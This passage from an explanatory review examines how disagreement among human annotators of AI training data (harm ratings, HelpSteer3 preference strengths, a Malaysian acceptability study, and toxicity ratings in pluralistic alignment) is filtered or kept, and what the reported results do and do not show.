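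Filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of these prompts, but it does not seem to have removed particular demographic groups. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in consistency, although the researchers could not rule out small effects.

The filter changed the balance of opinion, because the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. A developer who filters for quality would therefore also get a stricter standard of harm.

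Whether filtering out inconsistent annotators is an improvement depends on why they tend to give more permissive ratings. Careless annotators may overlook real dangers, and then filtering them out corrects a bias. But people with more permissive views may pay more attention to wording and context, so their ratings vary for good reasons. Part of the correlation could also come from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

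### Strong preferences in HelpSteer3

Strength ratings might help to separate near-ties from real conflicts. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested what they add in HelpSteer3, whose annotators rate each preference from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). The researchers hid one annotator's judgment of a pair and kept the case if all the others preferred the same answer. They then checked whether the hidden judgment agreed:

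| Average strength among the other annotators | Hidden judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Stronger preferences were more reproducible. This fits the idea that people disagree more when two answers are close in quality, but Khorasani and colleagues point out that it would also fit if the difference in quality were the same and people judged some prompts less reliably than others.

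The perfect agreement in the lower rows is suspicious because HelpSteer3's developers had already filtered out the labels that agreed least. If two people strongly preferred A and a third preferred B, the filter would probably have removed the third label or the whole pair. The audit can't show how often strong preferences conflict, because most of those conflicts were removed before it. It also doesn't compare demographic groups, so we can't tell whether the filter removed some groups' labels more often than others'.

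### More than one acceptable answer

Some disagreement arises because people have to pick a winner even when they see none. For *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysians judged AI answers to locally relevant questions. They came from Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous communities and ranged in age from 18 to over 65. Three people saw each prompt with three answers, marked each answer as acceptable or not, and wrote a short reason. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence date, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

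On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to a majority. A method that keeps one winner would discard the others. If two annotators had to choose between answers they both accepted, their labels might differ even though neither objected to the other's choice.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers, which is close to the observed 79%. The count alone therefore can't show that the participants had coherent points of view. Their written reasons are better evidence, and the paper gives examples that reflect local, practical or cultural considerations.

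### Keeping the dissenting ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied a larger and better-documented group. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online research platform, and had each rate five AI answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives, older adults and gender minorities were underrepresented. Raters gave different scores to the same answer about 85% of the time, counting differences as small as one point on a five-point scale.

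Some of the disagreement was between groups. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, after adjustment for age, country, politics and ethnicity. Random errors equally common in both groups would not produce such a gap. But group membership explains only a little of the disagreement. Agreement about toxicity within each gender, political or ethnic group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

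The researchers then trained models on the toxicity ratings after handling disagreement in five ways, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers:

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rating for each answer | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

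Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that developers should not treat it as noise. Requiring full agreement did poorly, but this is weak support for their conclusion because the rule leaves only about one answer in seven to train on. The rule is also less likely to keep answers that groups such as men and women rate differently.

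Averaging is a fairer comparison with majority voting because both use one rating per answer, and it still performs almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging is also the standard way to reduce random error. If every answer had one true level of toxicity and the raters measured it imprecisely, the average would usually be closer to the truth than a majority rating or a single one. We'd therefore expect keeping dissent to help whether the dissent was a real difference of values or error. To separate the two, the researchers would have had to ask the same people about the same answers again.
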